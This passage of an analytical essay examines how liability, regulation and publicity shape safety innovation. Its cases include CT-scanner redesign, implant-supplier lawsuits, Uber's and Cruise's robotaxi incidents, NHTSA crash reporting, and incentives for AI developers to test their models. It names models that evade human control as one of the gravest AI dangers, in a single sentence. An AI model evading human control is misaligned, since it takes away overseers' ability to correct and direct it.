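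American product liability law falls between these two rules. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan describes it as a complex mix of negligence-like and stricter rules. A plaintiff must usually show that the product was defective, and courts often judge a design by weighing its risks against its benefits. Ramakrishnan writes that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers.

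### Radiation overdoses and safer scanners

In October 2009 the Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles disclosed that it had given 206 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation during brain scans. The hospital had made an error in the settings when it reconfigured a CT scanner. The New York Times ran more than 20 articles on medical radiation over two years, and press coverage rose sharply in 2010. The FDA eventually learned of about 385 overexposed patients at six hospitals. It concluded that the scanners' manufacturers, GE and Toshiba, had not broken its rules.

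Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, treated the publicity as a natural experiment. They compared eight patent categories for features that reduce radiation risk, such as shielding and exposure control, with 132 categories for other features of the same kinds of device. Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the second group from the change in the first. This removes the effect of anything that influences both groups equally, such as a general rise in spending on scanners.

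If the safety categories had followed the other categories, each would have averaged 1.63 patent applications a year from 2010 to 2015. They averaged 1.78 more, an increase of about 110 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval is about 12 to 207 percent, and it may understate the uncertainty because there are only eight safety categories.

The estimated increase also depends on the comparison group. If firms moved engineers from image quality to safety, patents in the comparison categories would fall and the increase would look too large. Galasso and Luo therefore repeated the analysis with more distant technologies, including medical implants and diagnostic devices that use no radiation. In most of these estimates, the increase was between 56 and 87 percent. It was 36 percent when they used implants as the comparison and left out every firm that patented in both groups.

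The inventions also reached the market. Applications to the FDA for new radiation diagnostic devices rose by about 30 percent relative to other devices, and nearly all of the increase came from applications that mentioned radiation dose.

Some of the new features were simple, such as dose displays and warnings when a setting exceeded a threshold. Others required manufacturers to change how a scanner builds its images. One method, iterative reconstruction, starts with a guess at the image and improves it step by step, which can reduce the radiation dose by up to 90 percent. Engineers had known about it since the 1970s but shelved it because each image slice took about 45 minutes, compared with 30 seconds for the standard method. It was still slower after 2010, and radiologists had to get used to images that looked artificially smooth.

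Liability rules did not change during this period, and Galasso and Luo attribute the inventions to customers' greater fear of radiation. High-dose scans fell by about 20 percent relative to other imaging, and hospitals became more likely to replace or upgrade their CT scanners. Lawsuits may have contributed, since a hospital that buys a safer scanner reduces its risk of being sued. Galasso and Luo had earlier found that medical-device patenting fell in states that reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice suits. This finding is more direct evidence that liability can encourage invention, but it does not show how many of the lost inventions concerned safety.

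Regulation is another possible cause. In February 2010 the FDA announced plans for stringent measures on radiation from medical imaging. OncLive's *FDA, Legislators, Professional Groups, and Manufacturers to Address Medical Radiation Risks* (2010) observed that manufacturers often hurry to fix a problem to prevent tighter rules. Galasso and Luo reply that the FDA's recommendations covered only the simpler features, such as warnings, and not iterative reconstruction. But a manufacturer that feared stricter rules later might have done more than the FDA then recommended.

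### Lawsuits against the suppliers of implant materials

In the 1980s Vitek was the leading American maker of jaw joint implants. Surgeons began to notice that the implants were breaking up and damaging bone, and in June 1990 Vitek filed for bankruptcy, facing many lawsuits. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer for the implants and could afford to pay.

DuPont faced 651 lawsuits from 1,605 patients and spouses over implants that each contained about five cents' worth of its material. It won every case that went to trial, but the litigation lasted ten years and cost more than $40 million, or about $61,000 per lawsuit. During the same years, patients with silicone breast implants sued the suppliers of silicone.

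Suppliers had long relied on legal doctrines that protected sellers of raw materials, and DuPont had told implant makers to use their own medical judgment. After the lawsuits, DuPont refused to sell materials for permanent implants, and several other large suppliers left the market. In an industry survey, about 60 percent of suppliers were unwilling to serve implant makers, and their main stated reason was fear of product liability suits.

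Galasso and Luo (2019) measured the effect on invention in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* by comparing patent categories for implants with those for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. They excluded jaw and breast implants, which had set off the lawsuits, so the results concern other implants, such as heart valves and replacement joints. After 1990, implant categories averaged 0.56 fewer patents a year than the 1.54 expected from the comparison, or 36 percent fewer. The gap opened in 1990 and widened as more suppliers withdrew.

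Implant patenting might also have fallen because patients became afraid of implants in general, or because implant makers feared lawsuits against themselves. Foreign firms faced the same American patients and courts but could more easily buy materials outside the United States. Implant patenting by American firms fell significantly even relative to that of foreign firms, which suggests that the shortage of materials was an important cause. Patenting of the polymers themselves did not fall; implants were a tiny part of the suppliers' business. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022), the published version, reached the same conclusions.

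The fall in implant patenting does not show that patients were worse off. Galasso and Luo estimated the potential cost of the lost devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, but they did not subtract the injuries some of those devices might have caused. They also did not count safety inventions separately, so some of the missing patents may have been for safer heart valves and joints.

In 1998 Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which exempted suppliers from liability as long as they took no part in designing or producing the implants. Four to five years later, implant patenting gradually recovered relative to other devices. Galasso and Luo present this evidence as an illustration rather than a precise estimate. The recovery fits their explanation, but after such a long delay it could also have other causes.

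### Why the two groups of firms responded differently

The scanner makers and the material suppliers differed in what they could do about the risk.

| | Radiation devices | Implants |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Publicity about overdoses, 2009–2010 | Lawsuits against suppliers, from 1990 |
| Firms under pressure | Makers of the devices | Suppliers of raw materials |
| What those firms could do | Redesign the device | Raise prices, demand protection in contracts or stop selling |
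| Revenue at stake for them | A major product line | A tiny share of sales |
| Change in patents | Safety features up about 110 percent | Implants down about 36 percent |

Scanner makers controlled the design that exposed patients to radiation, and their customers would pay for a safer one. One imaging center in Minnesota advertised its low-dose scanner to patients, and its head of radiology called the technology "a real selling point." DuPont, by contrast, supplied the polymer for a jaw implant that Vitek had designed. DuPont could not make the implant safer by changing the polymer, so its simplest protection was to stop selling it.

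Galasso and Luo set out the supplier's choice in a simple model. Implant makers differ in how much they can pay for a unit of material once they have covered the cost of developing an implant. In the model's units, these amounts are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so at price p a share 1 − p of them buy. The material costs nothing to produce, but each unit sold brings an expected legal cost of l. The supplier's profit is therefore:

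(p − l)(1 − p)

This is highest when p = (1 + l)/2. The results for three levels of legal cost are:

- l = 0: the price is 0.50, and half of the implant makers buy the material and develop a product
- l = 0.5: the price is 0.75, and a quarter of them do
- l = 1 or more: no price is profitable, so the supplier withdraws and nobody develops an implant

In this model liability can only reduce invention, because the supplier cannot make the implant safer. When a firm can redesign its product, liability also gives it a reason to invent. Galasso and Luo (2023), in *Managing Medical Device Liability Through Innovation*, therefore advise device firms to consider liability when they first develop a product as well as when someone sues. They add that safety features differ in how much customers will pay for them and in how well they protect the firm in court.

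The implant case may be relevant to AI. A developer of general-purpose models also supplies many industries, and it could refuse to serve one of them, such as medicine, if lawsuits from that industry cost more than the sales are worth. Galasso and Luo mention AI and robotics as fields where this could happen. Unlike DuPont, though, a model developer can often make its product safer for the people who eventually use it.

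### The level at which liability starts to reduce invention

The economists W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore studied large American manufacturers in the 1980s. They reported in a 1993 article that research spending and new products rose with liability costs when those costs were low to moderate, but fell when they were very high. A firm facing moderate liability costs can lower them by developing a safer product, but very high costs can exceed what even an improved product would earn.

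As Galasso and Luo explain, Viscusi and Moore measured liability by what firms spent on liability insurance, and compared firms with one another rather than tracking the same firms through a change in the law. Firms that invent more may need more insurance because new products carry unfamiliar risks, so part of the upward slope could come from invention increasing liability.

The turning point also can't be the same dollar figure for every firm. A firm facing legal costs of $1 million a year may have reason to improve a product that earns $100 million, but it has reason to abandon one that earns a few thousand dollars, as DuPont's sales for jaw implants did. The chance of an enormous loss may matter as much as the average cost, since a supplier can't easily insure against a risk that nobody knows how to estimate.

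Lawsuits can also affect the introduction of new products without affecting research. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo studied leading device firms and found that both the firms facing lawsuits and others in the same device category became less likely to introduce new products. Their patenting did not slow, and the decline did not spread to other categories. Firms may have kept inventing but become more cautious about what they released.

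### A reason not to investigate

The manager deciding whether to spend another month on testing now has a reason not to. If the tests reveal a fault and she launches anyway, an injured customer's lawyer can show the results to a jury, whereas the lawyer would have less evidence if she had never run them.

The company's own research can hurt it by supplying the missing proof that the product caused an injury, which is often the hardest part of a claim. The research may also show that the company knew of the danger, which can lead a jury to award punitive damages, meant to punish the company, on top of the victim's compensation.

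A written comparison of costs and lives could be especially damaging in court. Suppose a car maker compares the cost of a safer design with the value of the lives it would save, rejects the design and is sued after a fatal crash. Jurors who read the comparison might conclude that the company had estimated the deaths and accepted them, and might punish it more heavily than a company that had never done the analysis.

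A company lawyer who expects such a jury has reason to discourage written analysis, even though the analysis might have shown that the safer design was worth its cost. Most lawsuits settle before reaching a jury, but what a jury might award affects the size of the settlement.

Ramakrishnan applies the same reasoning to frontier AI developers in his 2026 article in the Yale Journal on Regulation. These companies hold most of the expertise and information needed to understand their models, so the public depends on them to discover the dangers. Some of the gravest dangers, such as models that evade human control or help someone make a biological weapon, are still poorly understood, so research into them matters most, and liability could discourage it.

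Liability may also favor products whose harms are hard to trace. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can log what users do, but if it publishes the model for anyone to download, the victim of a cyberattack may be unable to prove which model the attacker used. Ramakrishnan points out that a developer can therefore reduce its legal risk by making the model downloadable, which is the more dangerous form of release.

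He argues from incentives and from experience with toxic substances and other dangerous products, not from measurements of how much AI developers test. Market pressure also discourages firms from sharing bad news about a product, so it would be hard to tell how much of any silence was due to lawsuits.

### Possible remedies

A company that tests carefully can use its records to prove that it took reasonable care. OpenAI has cited its testing in response to a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, while the family alleges that the company rushed the release over safety researchers' objections. Internal records can thus help either side, and a company can't know which until it has done the research.

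Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability would only partly solve the problem. Plaintiffs would no longer need to show what the company knew, but evidence of knowledge could still lead to punitive damages. Evidence that the product caused harm would also become more dangerous to the company, because careful conduct would no longer be a defense.

He proposes instead that courts treat certain obvious malfunctions, such as a chatbot encouraging suicide, as evidence of negligence in themselves. A jury could then find against the developer without further proof of carelessness. A stronger version would require the developer to prove it had been careful. Ignorance would then protect the developer much less, and good testing records would be its best defense.

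Protected reporting would prevent plaintiffs from using certain safety reports in court. In American health care, a 2005 federal law does this for reports that hospitals and doctors send to approved patient safety organizations, but plaintiffs can still obtain medical records. A similar rule for AI could make developers more willing to share what they find. But if it covered too much, a company could hide evidence of a known danger by putting it in a protected report, so the underlying test results would probably have to remain available to plaintiffs.

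A duty to disclose has a different weakness, which is that a developer that does not look for problems has fewer to report. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, but only its penalties for false statements about risk management put some pressure on them to investigate. Regulators of other products can go further, as the EPA can by ordering companies to test chemicals.

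Legislatures could also penalize developers for remaining ignorant of the harm they cause. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for developers that harm someone and either failed to take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm or had not hired independent investigators. After a catastrophe, directors and officers could be personally liable for not having hired those investigators.

The extra damages for not studying a hazard would have to be large. Suppose a written study raises a company's expected legal costs from $1 million to $3 million. Skipping it saves $2 million, plus the cost of the research. If the company thinks it has a 10 percent chance of having to pay the extra damages, they must exceed $20 million before the study is worth doing.

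Even very large damages have little effect on a company that could not pay them. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with assets of $5 billion whose model could cause $200 billion of harm. It can choose among three safety programs:

| Program | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm | Developer's expected loss if always liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
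| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

The advanced program costs $40 million more than the basic one and prevents $1 billion of expected harm. Under strict liability, it reduces the developer's own expected loss by only $25 million, so the developer would lose money by adopting it. Under negligence, adopting it could save the developer money, because a developer that a court would find careful avoids its entire expected loss of $50 million.

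Ramakrishnan takes this as a reason to prefer a negligence rule and argues that this rule would give the developer a significant incentive to adopt either of the better programs. But the comprehensive program costs $190 million more than the basic one, and no liability rule can save this developer more than $50 million. The developer would need another reason to adopt that program, such as a legal requirement.

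He concludes that the law must require frontier developers to investigate and reduce risks before anyone is harmed, and must give independent experts or officials the power to check their work. In 2024 he argued in the Wall Street Journal that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged, but he now writes that they are emerging.

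## Crashes and regulators in automated driving

Ramakrishnan wants outsiders to be able to check how AI developers handle risk before anyone is harmed. In automated driving, outsiders have mostly been able to check how companies handle risk after a crash, when investigators could interview staff and read internal documents. Their reports describe how much priority the company gave safety before the crash. The dates in these reports also help to show whether the crash, a regulator or the market led the company to change.

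### Uber's test program in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's automated driving system was in control, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but does not assign legal fault, examined both the car and the company.

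According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had not designed it to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk. The company had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking, and its own system would not brake hard if doing so could only reduce the severity of a crash, not prevent it. The Uber employee supervising the car was looking at her phone. The NTSB gave her inattention as the probable cause but also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture.

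The Uber division that ran the tests had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations handled safety as an extra duty and had no safety experience. Uber's rules banned operators from using phones and required them to take drug tests, but Uber never tested the operator in the Tempe crash. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings unless someone had reported a problem. Even so, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018.

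In autumn 2017 Uber had also reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one, which it told investigators let it run more test vehicles. The remaining operator had to watch the road and record notes on a tablet. Earlier incidents had not prompted a similar concern for safety. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash* reported that Uber's test vehicles had been in 37 other crashes and incidents since September 2016, most of them minor. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said Uber "unfortunately did not make safety the top priority", according to The Express Tribune's *Uber, distracted backup driver cited by NTSB in fatal self-driving crash*.

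Arizona and federal law required very little of companies testing automated cars. Arizona had no application process for testing. A 2015 order from the governor required only that someone, inside or outside the car, be able to direct its movement if necessary. A second order, from 1 March 2018, required companies to file a statement if they tested cars with nobody inside, but Uber always had an operator aboard, so it filed nothing. The federal regulator, NHTSA, invited developers to submit voluntary safety self-assessments, which it did not evaluate. By late 2019 only 16 companies had submitted one, while 62 had permits to test in California.

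### What Uber changed after the crash

Uber stopped all its road tests the next day. Arizona's governor suspended its testing a week later, so his order cannot explain why Uber stopped. When the company resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, it had made the following changes:

| | At the time of the crash | From December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Operators in each car | One | Two |
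| Top test speed | 45 mph | 25 mph |
| Volvo's emergency braking | Off during automated driving | On |
| Pedestrians outside crosswalks | System did not expect them | System can predict that they will cross |
| Checks on attention | Supervisors rarely watched recordings | Camera sounds an alert and notifies a supervisor |
| Responsibility for safety | Head of operations | Separate department with an experienced head |

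Several of these changes were more than symbolic compliance, since Uber now tested more slowly and with twice as many people per car. Uber also simulated the Tempe crash with its September 2018 software and found that the car would have braked in time. But the company ran that simulation itself, on a situation its engineers had studied for months.

The crash explains these changes better than any legal requirement does. The NTSB attributed the reorganization largely to an outside review that Uber had commissioned. Arizona had not tightened its rules by late 2019, so other developers could still test there as Uber had. Pennsylvania responded in July 2018 with guidance strongly influenced by the Tempe crash. For tests above 25 mph, the state asked for either a second operator or extra training for a single operator. Uber stayed at or below that speed and used two operators anyway.

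Fear of future rules or lawsuits may still have mattered, because a fatal crash makes both more likely. Criminal law put little pressure on the company itself. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and the operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment. There is also no long record of how the new safety program worked. Uber expected to complete it by 2024 but agreed in December 2020 to sell the division to Aurora, another developer.

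### What Cruise told regulators

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, which was majority-owned by General Motors (GM). The taxi hit her, stopped, and then pulled over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. The car's software had classified the impact as a side collision, according to Fortune (2024).

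GM and Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate what Cruise had told officials. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. Cruise (2024) filed the report with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services. Together with federal records, it gives this order of events:

- **3 October:** By morning, Cruise's leaders and more than 100 employees knew about the dragging. That day the company briefed NHTSA, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), the mayor's office and others.
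- **16 October:** NHTSA began investigating whether Cruise's cars took enough care around pedestrians.
- **24 October:** The DMV suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars, alleging that the company had not disclosed the dragging.
- **1 December:** The utilities commission ordered Cruise to explain why it should not face sanctions for giving incomplete information.

In the briefings on 3 October, Cruise's staff played, or tried to play, a 45-second video that included the dragging. According to Insurance Journal's *GM's Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess* (2024), they chose the full version after some debate because they feared a shorter one would look like concealment. But in three meetings, poor internet connections probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. The DMV said it learned about the dragging from another agency. The police,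 the fire department and the city's transport agency did see the whole video that day and discussed the dragging with Cruise.

Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had not set out to deceive regulators. According to Fortune, the firm blamed poor leadership, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators and a basic misunderstanding of the company's duty to be open with the government. Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting news reports that blamed their car rather than the hit-and-run driver for the accident, and they seem to have treated the briefings partly as a public relations problem. But officials needed to know why the car had moved with a person underneath it.

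The law firm worked for Cruise and GM, did not interview the regulators, and could not establish which video the DMV had seen. It also did not examine whether Cruise's cars or safety procedures were adequate, so its findings are evidence of how candid Cruise was, and only weak evidence of how much testing it did. The firm's conclusion that nobody meant to deceive became harder to accept in November 2024, when Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence NHTSA's investigation.

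### Lost permits compared with fines

In January 2024 Cruise faced a possible fine of $1.5 million over the alleged cover-up and offered to pay $75,000, according to Fortune. It eventually paid the utilities commission $112,500. NHTSA imposed a separate $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports, and the agreement with prosecutors added a $500,000 criminal fine. The three penalties totaled about $2.1 million, equal to about seven hours of GM's losses on Cruise in 2023, which were roughly $2.7 billion for the year.

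The suspension had a much larger effect. Cruise kept its driverless taxis running for three weeks after the crash and halted them across the country only after the DMV suspended its permit. No regulator had yet fined the company. The timing makes the suspension the best explanation for the halt, although public anger was also growing. The utilities commission also suspended Cruise's permission to operate, according to SiliconANGLE's *No intentional deception found in Cruise's handling of October accident* (2024). Large layoffs and a change of senior management followed.

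A fine has a known maximum, and a company can pay it and carry on. A suspension costs more each day it lasts, and the company can end it only by convincing the regulator that the problem is solved. Managers therefore cannot treat a suspension as a price for carrying on, the way the parents in Haifa seem to have treated their fine. The cost also depends on what the company hopes to earn in the future, so a permit can matter greatly to a company with few current sales.

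But losing a permit does not necessarily make a company's product safer. In December 2024 GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business, in which it had invested more than $10 billion. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business. That explanation is plausible, because Cruise was losing a great deal of money before the crash. But the suspension probably made the business case worse, since Waymo could expand while Cruise had no driverless service. As with the suppliers of implant materials, legal pressure may have contributed to Cruise leaving the market instead of improving its product.

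Other companies could also draw different lessons from the suspension, because the DMV objected both to the danger from the cars and to Cruise's account of the crash. A rival that wanted to avoid suspension might have tested its cars more thoroughly, briefed officials more carefully, or done both.

### The federal duty to report crashes

NHTSA says it began investigating Cruise after receiving two reports of crashes involving pedestrians. The agency's Standing General Order, first issued in June 2021, requires such reports from companies that NHTSA lists by name, including carmakers, robotaxi operators and software suppliers.

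It distinguishes automated driving systems, which can do all the driving under at least some conditions, from driver assistance that can steer and control speed but needs constant human supervision. Tesla's Autopilot is an example of the latter. A crash counts if the system was in use at any time from 30 seconds before it began until it ended. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025, the deadlines are:

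| Result of the crash | Automated driving | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, an air bag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | Five days | Five days |
| A vehicle towed away, but none of the above | Five days | No report |
| Only property damage, probably above $1,000 | 15th of the following month | No report |
| Only property damage, probably $1,000 or less | 15th of the following month, if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report |

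The five days start when the company receives notice of the crash. A news story or a customer's complaint counts as notice, even if the company has not verified it. If some details are missing, the company must send what it has and update the report later.

Before the 2025 amendment, companies had one day to make their first report of a serious crash. The amendment significantly eased some reporting duties, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. NHTSA's chief counsel, Peter Simshauser, said the changes would let manufacturers "spend less time on unnecessary process" while still improving safety (FleetOwner, *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations*, 2025).

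The penalty for a late, incomplete or false report is up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. A report filed 30 days late could therefore cost a company up to about $836,000. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla because many of its reports had arrived months after the crashes. Tesla attributed the delays to a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

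### Whether reporting changed safety work

No study seems to have tested whether the order led companies to test more, hire more safety staff or fix faults sooner. The Cruise case shows one way the order could affect a product. The crash reports led NHTSA to open an investigation, which it closed after Cruise recalled its software. But the October crash was so widely publicized that NHTSA would probably have investigated it even without the reports.

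The public clearly knows more about crashes than it did. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) used the federal data to estimate that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling. Accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles still tripled in a year because the company put more cars on the road. The order does not require companies to report their total mileage, so anyone calculating a rate needs another source for it. Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep their written description of a crash confidential, which makes it harder for outsiders to learn what went wrong.

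The order's effect on companies would be difficult to measure because it applied to the whole industry at once and there are no equivalent national records from before 2021. The 2025 amendment offers a possible comparison. Companies no longer have to report driver-assistance crashes in which the only serious result was a towed vehicle, but they must still report such crashes for automated driving. A researcher with access to internal records could check whether companies became slower to investigate the crashes they no longer had to report.

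Reporting requirements can also lead companies to behave less safely. California requires companies to report how often their automated systems disengage and hand control back to a person. The NTSB cited Koopman and Osyk's criticism that a company could lower this number by letting the system keep driving when it should stop. Crashes are harder to hide because they leave damage and often witnesses, but the company still decides how to describe them. Cruise left out of its account of a 2023 crash that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

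### Waymo's freeway ban

In May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway rides after some taxis drove into construction zones. It recalled about 3,900 vehicles in June and resumed the rides in July. On 5 November three of its taxis entered a closed construction zone near Burlingame, California, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*.

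The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard". The restriction applies to Waymo's permits for public service and for driverless testing (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). Waymo can return once it shows it has corrected the problem. The DMV said the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and the changes Waymo made after May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

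This was a narrower measure than Cruise's suspension, because Waymo could continue on ordinary streets. But without freeways, trips may take longer and cost more, which makes it harder to compete with Uber and Lyft, as Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* noted. This commercial pressure may help explain why Waymo returned to freeways in July with a fix that proved inadequate.

Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo also stopped freeway rides in other states, where California's DMV has no authority. Nobody had been hurt in the construction zones, so an injury there cannot explain the decision. The DMV's order is the most likely reason, although the video of the highway patrol incident had also spread widely. Waymo may have reasoned that software judged unsafe in California would be hard to defend after a crash in Arizona.

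*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on the repair. The other followed a collision and concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. Waymo had finished that second repair on 6 November, five days before the DMV's ban, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The collision therefore explains the second repair better than the ban does.

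On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's 2025 school bus recall had worked. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. If its cars did improve by March, the November inquiry cannot have been the cause, but NHTSA's earlier investigation, which began in October 2025, or complaints from schools might have been. Austin's school district alone had documented 19 violations. The absence of citations is weak evidence of improvement, however, because someone has to see and record a violation before a citation can be issued.

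### Tesla and the federal rules

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a 2019 crash in which a car using Autopilot killed Naibel Benavides Leon. The jury held the driver mainly responsible but assigned Tesla a third of the blame, and $200 million of the award was punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. The award was more than 100 times Cruise's total fines, so a jury can threaten a company with a far larger loss than regulators usually do.

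The verdict came six years after the crash, which makes its influence on Tesla's engineering hard to trace. In December 2023, before the verdict, Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen Autopilot's warnings to inattentive drivers. The more direct explanation for that recall is the long NHTSA investigation that preceded it, though the prospect of lawsuits may have added to the pressure. In April 2024 NHTSA began investigating whether the recall had worked.

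Federal officials have since relaxed some general rules while continuing to investigate individual companies. In April 2025 they extended a program of exemptions from vehicle standards to cars built in the United States (Mayer Brown, 2025). They said this would speed up the development of automated vehicles. Automotive managers in the 2019 survey rated accidents as more important after reading a similar message from NHTSA, but there is no evidence that developers tested more after the 2025 announcement. NHTSA opened an investigation the day after Tesla launched its Cybercab in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times.

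NHTSA can investigate defects and require recalls, but it does not license robotaxi services. A company that satisfies the federal agency can still lose its California permit, and the loss matters more if the company does much of its business there.

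## Responsible-AI teams and the use of law to win resources

Before the Tempe crash, nobody in Uber's test division had safety as their main job. Many technology companies now employ people to work on responsible AI, which includes checking systems for bias, privacy problems and dangerous errors. These employees rarely control the budget or the launch date, so they have to persuade the managers who do. The law can help them, because a manager who would dismiss an ethical concern may hesitate to dismiss a warning that the company could be breaking the law.

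Privacy officers were making this kind of argument before responsible-AI teams existed, and researchers have compared how they fared under different laws.

### Privacy officers in four countries

Bamberger and Mulligan's *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* presented the first study in fifteen years of how companies manage privacy. They interviewed American chief privacy officers whom other officers had identified as leaders. *Privacy in Europe* (Bamberger and Mulligan, 2013) added Germany, Spain and France. By then they had done more than 60 interviews, most at large companies.

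Privacy officers had the most power in Germany and the United States, although the two countries' laws are very different. According to the publisher's summary of Bamberger and Mulligan's *Privacy on the Ground* (2024), these two countries had the more ambiguous regulation. Companies in France and Spain, which had more rules, tended to focus on compliance procedures.

In the United States, the FTC policed privacy mainly through a general ban on "unfair or deceptive" practices. Companies could not tell from such a broad ban whether they were allowed to reuse customers' data in a new product, so senior managers relied on the privacy officer to judge what customers, campaigners and the FTC would accept. One officer's bosses asked for a wonderful privacy program and added, "you tell us what that means." Officers spent about half their time with people outside the company, which gave them knowledge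 their colleagues lacked. One company had 20 employees who worked only on privacy and another 300 who handled it within their business units.

French and Spanish companies faced detailed requirements for registering databases and using data. Regulators decided what the rules meant and companies followed them, so the companies had less reason to develop their own expertise. Officers in these countries often said that full compliance was impossible, while German officers were confident that they complied. A French officer who had worked in the other countries thought that officers in each country meant different things by "compliance". The Germans increasingly took it to mean running a sound program, while the French and Spanish relied more on formalities.

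Breach notification laws also strengthened privacy officers' case for funding. By the time of the study, 45 American states required companies to tell people when a security failure had exposed their information. Lapses that would once have gone unnoticed became news, and boards began to ask about privacy. Officers could then cite a competitor's breach as well as the law.

The effect of publicity about breaches depended on who used it. In Germany, the news reached works councils, which represent employees inside companies, and in the United States it reached privacy campaigners. Both groups mostly wanted companies to change their practices. Spanish consumer groups instead used breaches to seek fines, which companies regarded as manipulative. In a study of OSHA press releases, Johnson similarly found that publicity improved workplace safety only where unions were strong.

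These interviews do not show that vague laws work better than detailed ones. German privacy law is more detailed than American law, and it requires companies above a certain size to appoint an independent data protection officer with a protected job and direct access to the board. German officers had gained much of their power only recently, however, while the legal requirement stayed the same, and they attributed the gain to publicity, penalties and breaches. The four countries also differ in their unions, courts and campaign groups. Bamberger and Mulligan chose to interview leading officers, who were describing their own importance, and a larger privacy staff does not prove that customers' data were safer.

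Privacy officers also have limited influence. One American officer said a $500,000 request to research a change in privacy practice would fail because so few people outside the field understood it. The job may not last, either. Bloomberg Law's *Data Privacy Leaders Confront Identity Crisis as AI Takes Hold* (2025) reported that companies were creating fewer senior roles devoted only to privacy, and that some privacy officers were taking on AI as well.

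### Start-ups with experience of European data law

A start-up may have no privacy officer. *Ethical AI Development* (Bessen, Impink and Seamans, 2022) surveyed AI start-ups and found that 58 percent had adopted a set of AI principles. Adoption was more likely among start-ups affected by privacy regulation and among those that shared data with large technology companies.

The sacrifices a start-up made for its principles are better evidence of its priorities than the principles themselves, which are easy to write. *The Cost of Ethical AI Development for AI Startups*, a later version of the study by Bessen and Impink, found that start-ups with experience of privacy regulation were also more likely to make sacrifices to uphold their principles, such as dropping training data or turning down business. But *Start-ups and AI ethics*, by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, reports that 40 percent had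 never applied their policy in a way that led to such a sacrifice. If that means 40 percent of the start-ups with a policy, who were 58 percent of those surveyed, then about 35 percent of all those surveyed had made one (0.58 × 0.60 ≈ 0.35).

Boston University's *Ethics and AI Startups* (2021) reports that start-ups with bad experiences of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, were more likely to have adopted an AI policy. It suggests that they may have learned to handle complex rules while dealing with the GDPR. Consistent with this, about 70 percent of the AI start-ups in an earlier survey had created a new role to deal with the GDPR, according to the Reason Foundation's *GDPR and constraints for AI startups*. People hired into these roles may later argue for safeguards that the law doesn't require. The Reason Foundation, a think tank that favors free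 markets, considers the roles a burden because most of the firms had fewer than 50 employees.

Other differences between the start-ups could explain the result. Those with GDPR experience may be better established, handle more sensitive data or have more cautious customers. The study was observational, and the start-ups reported their own conduct.

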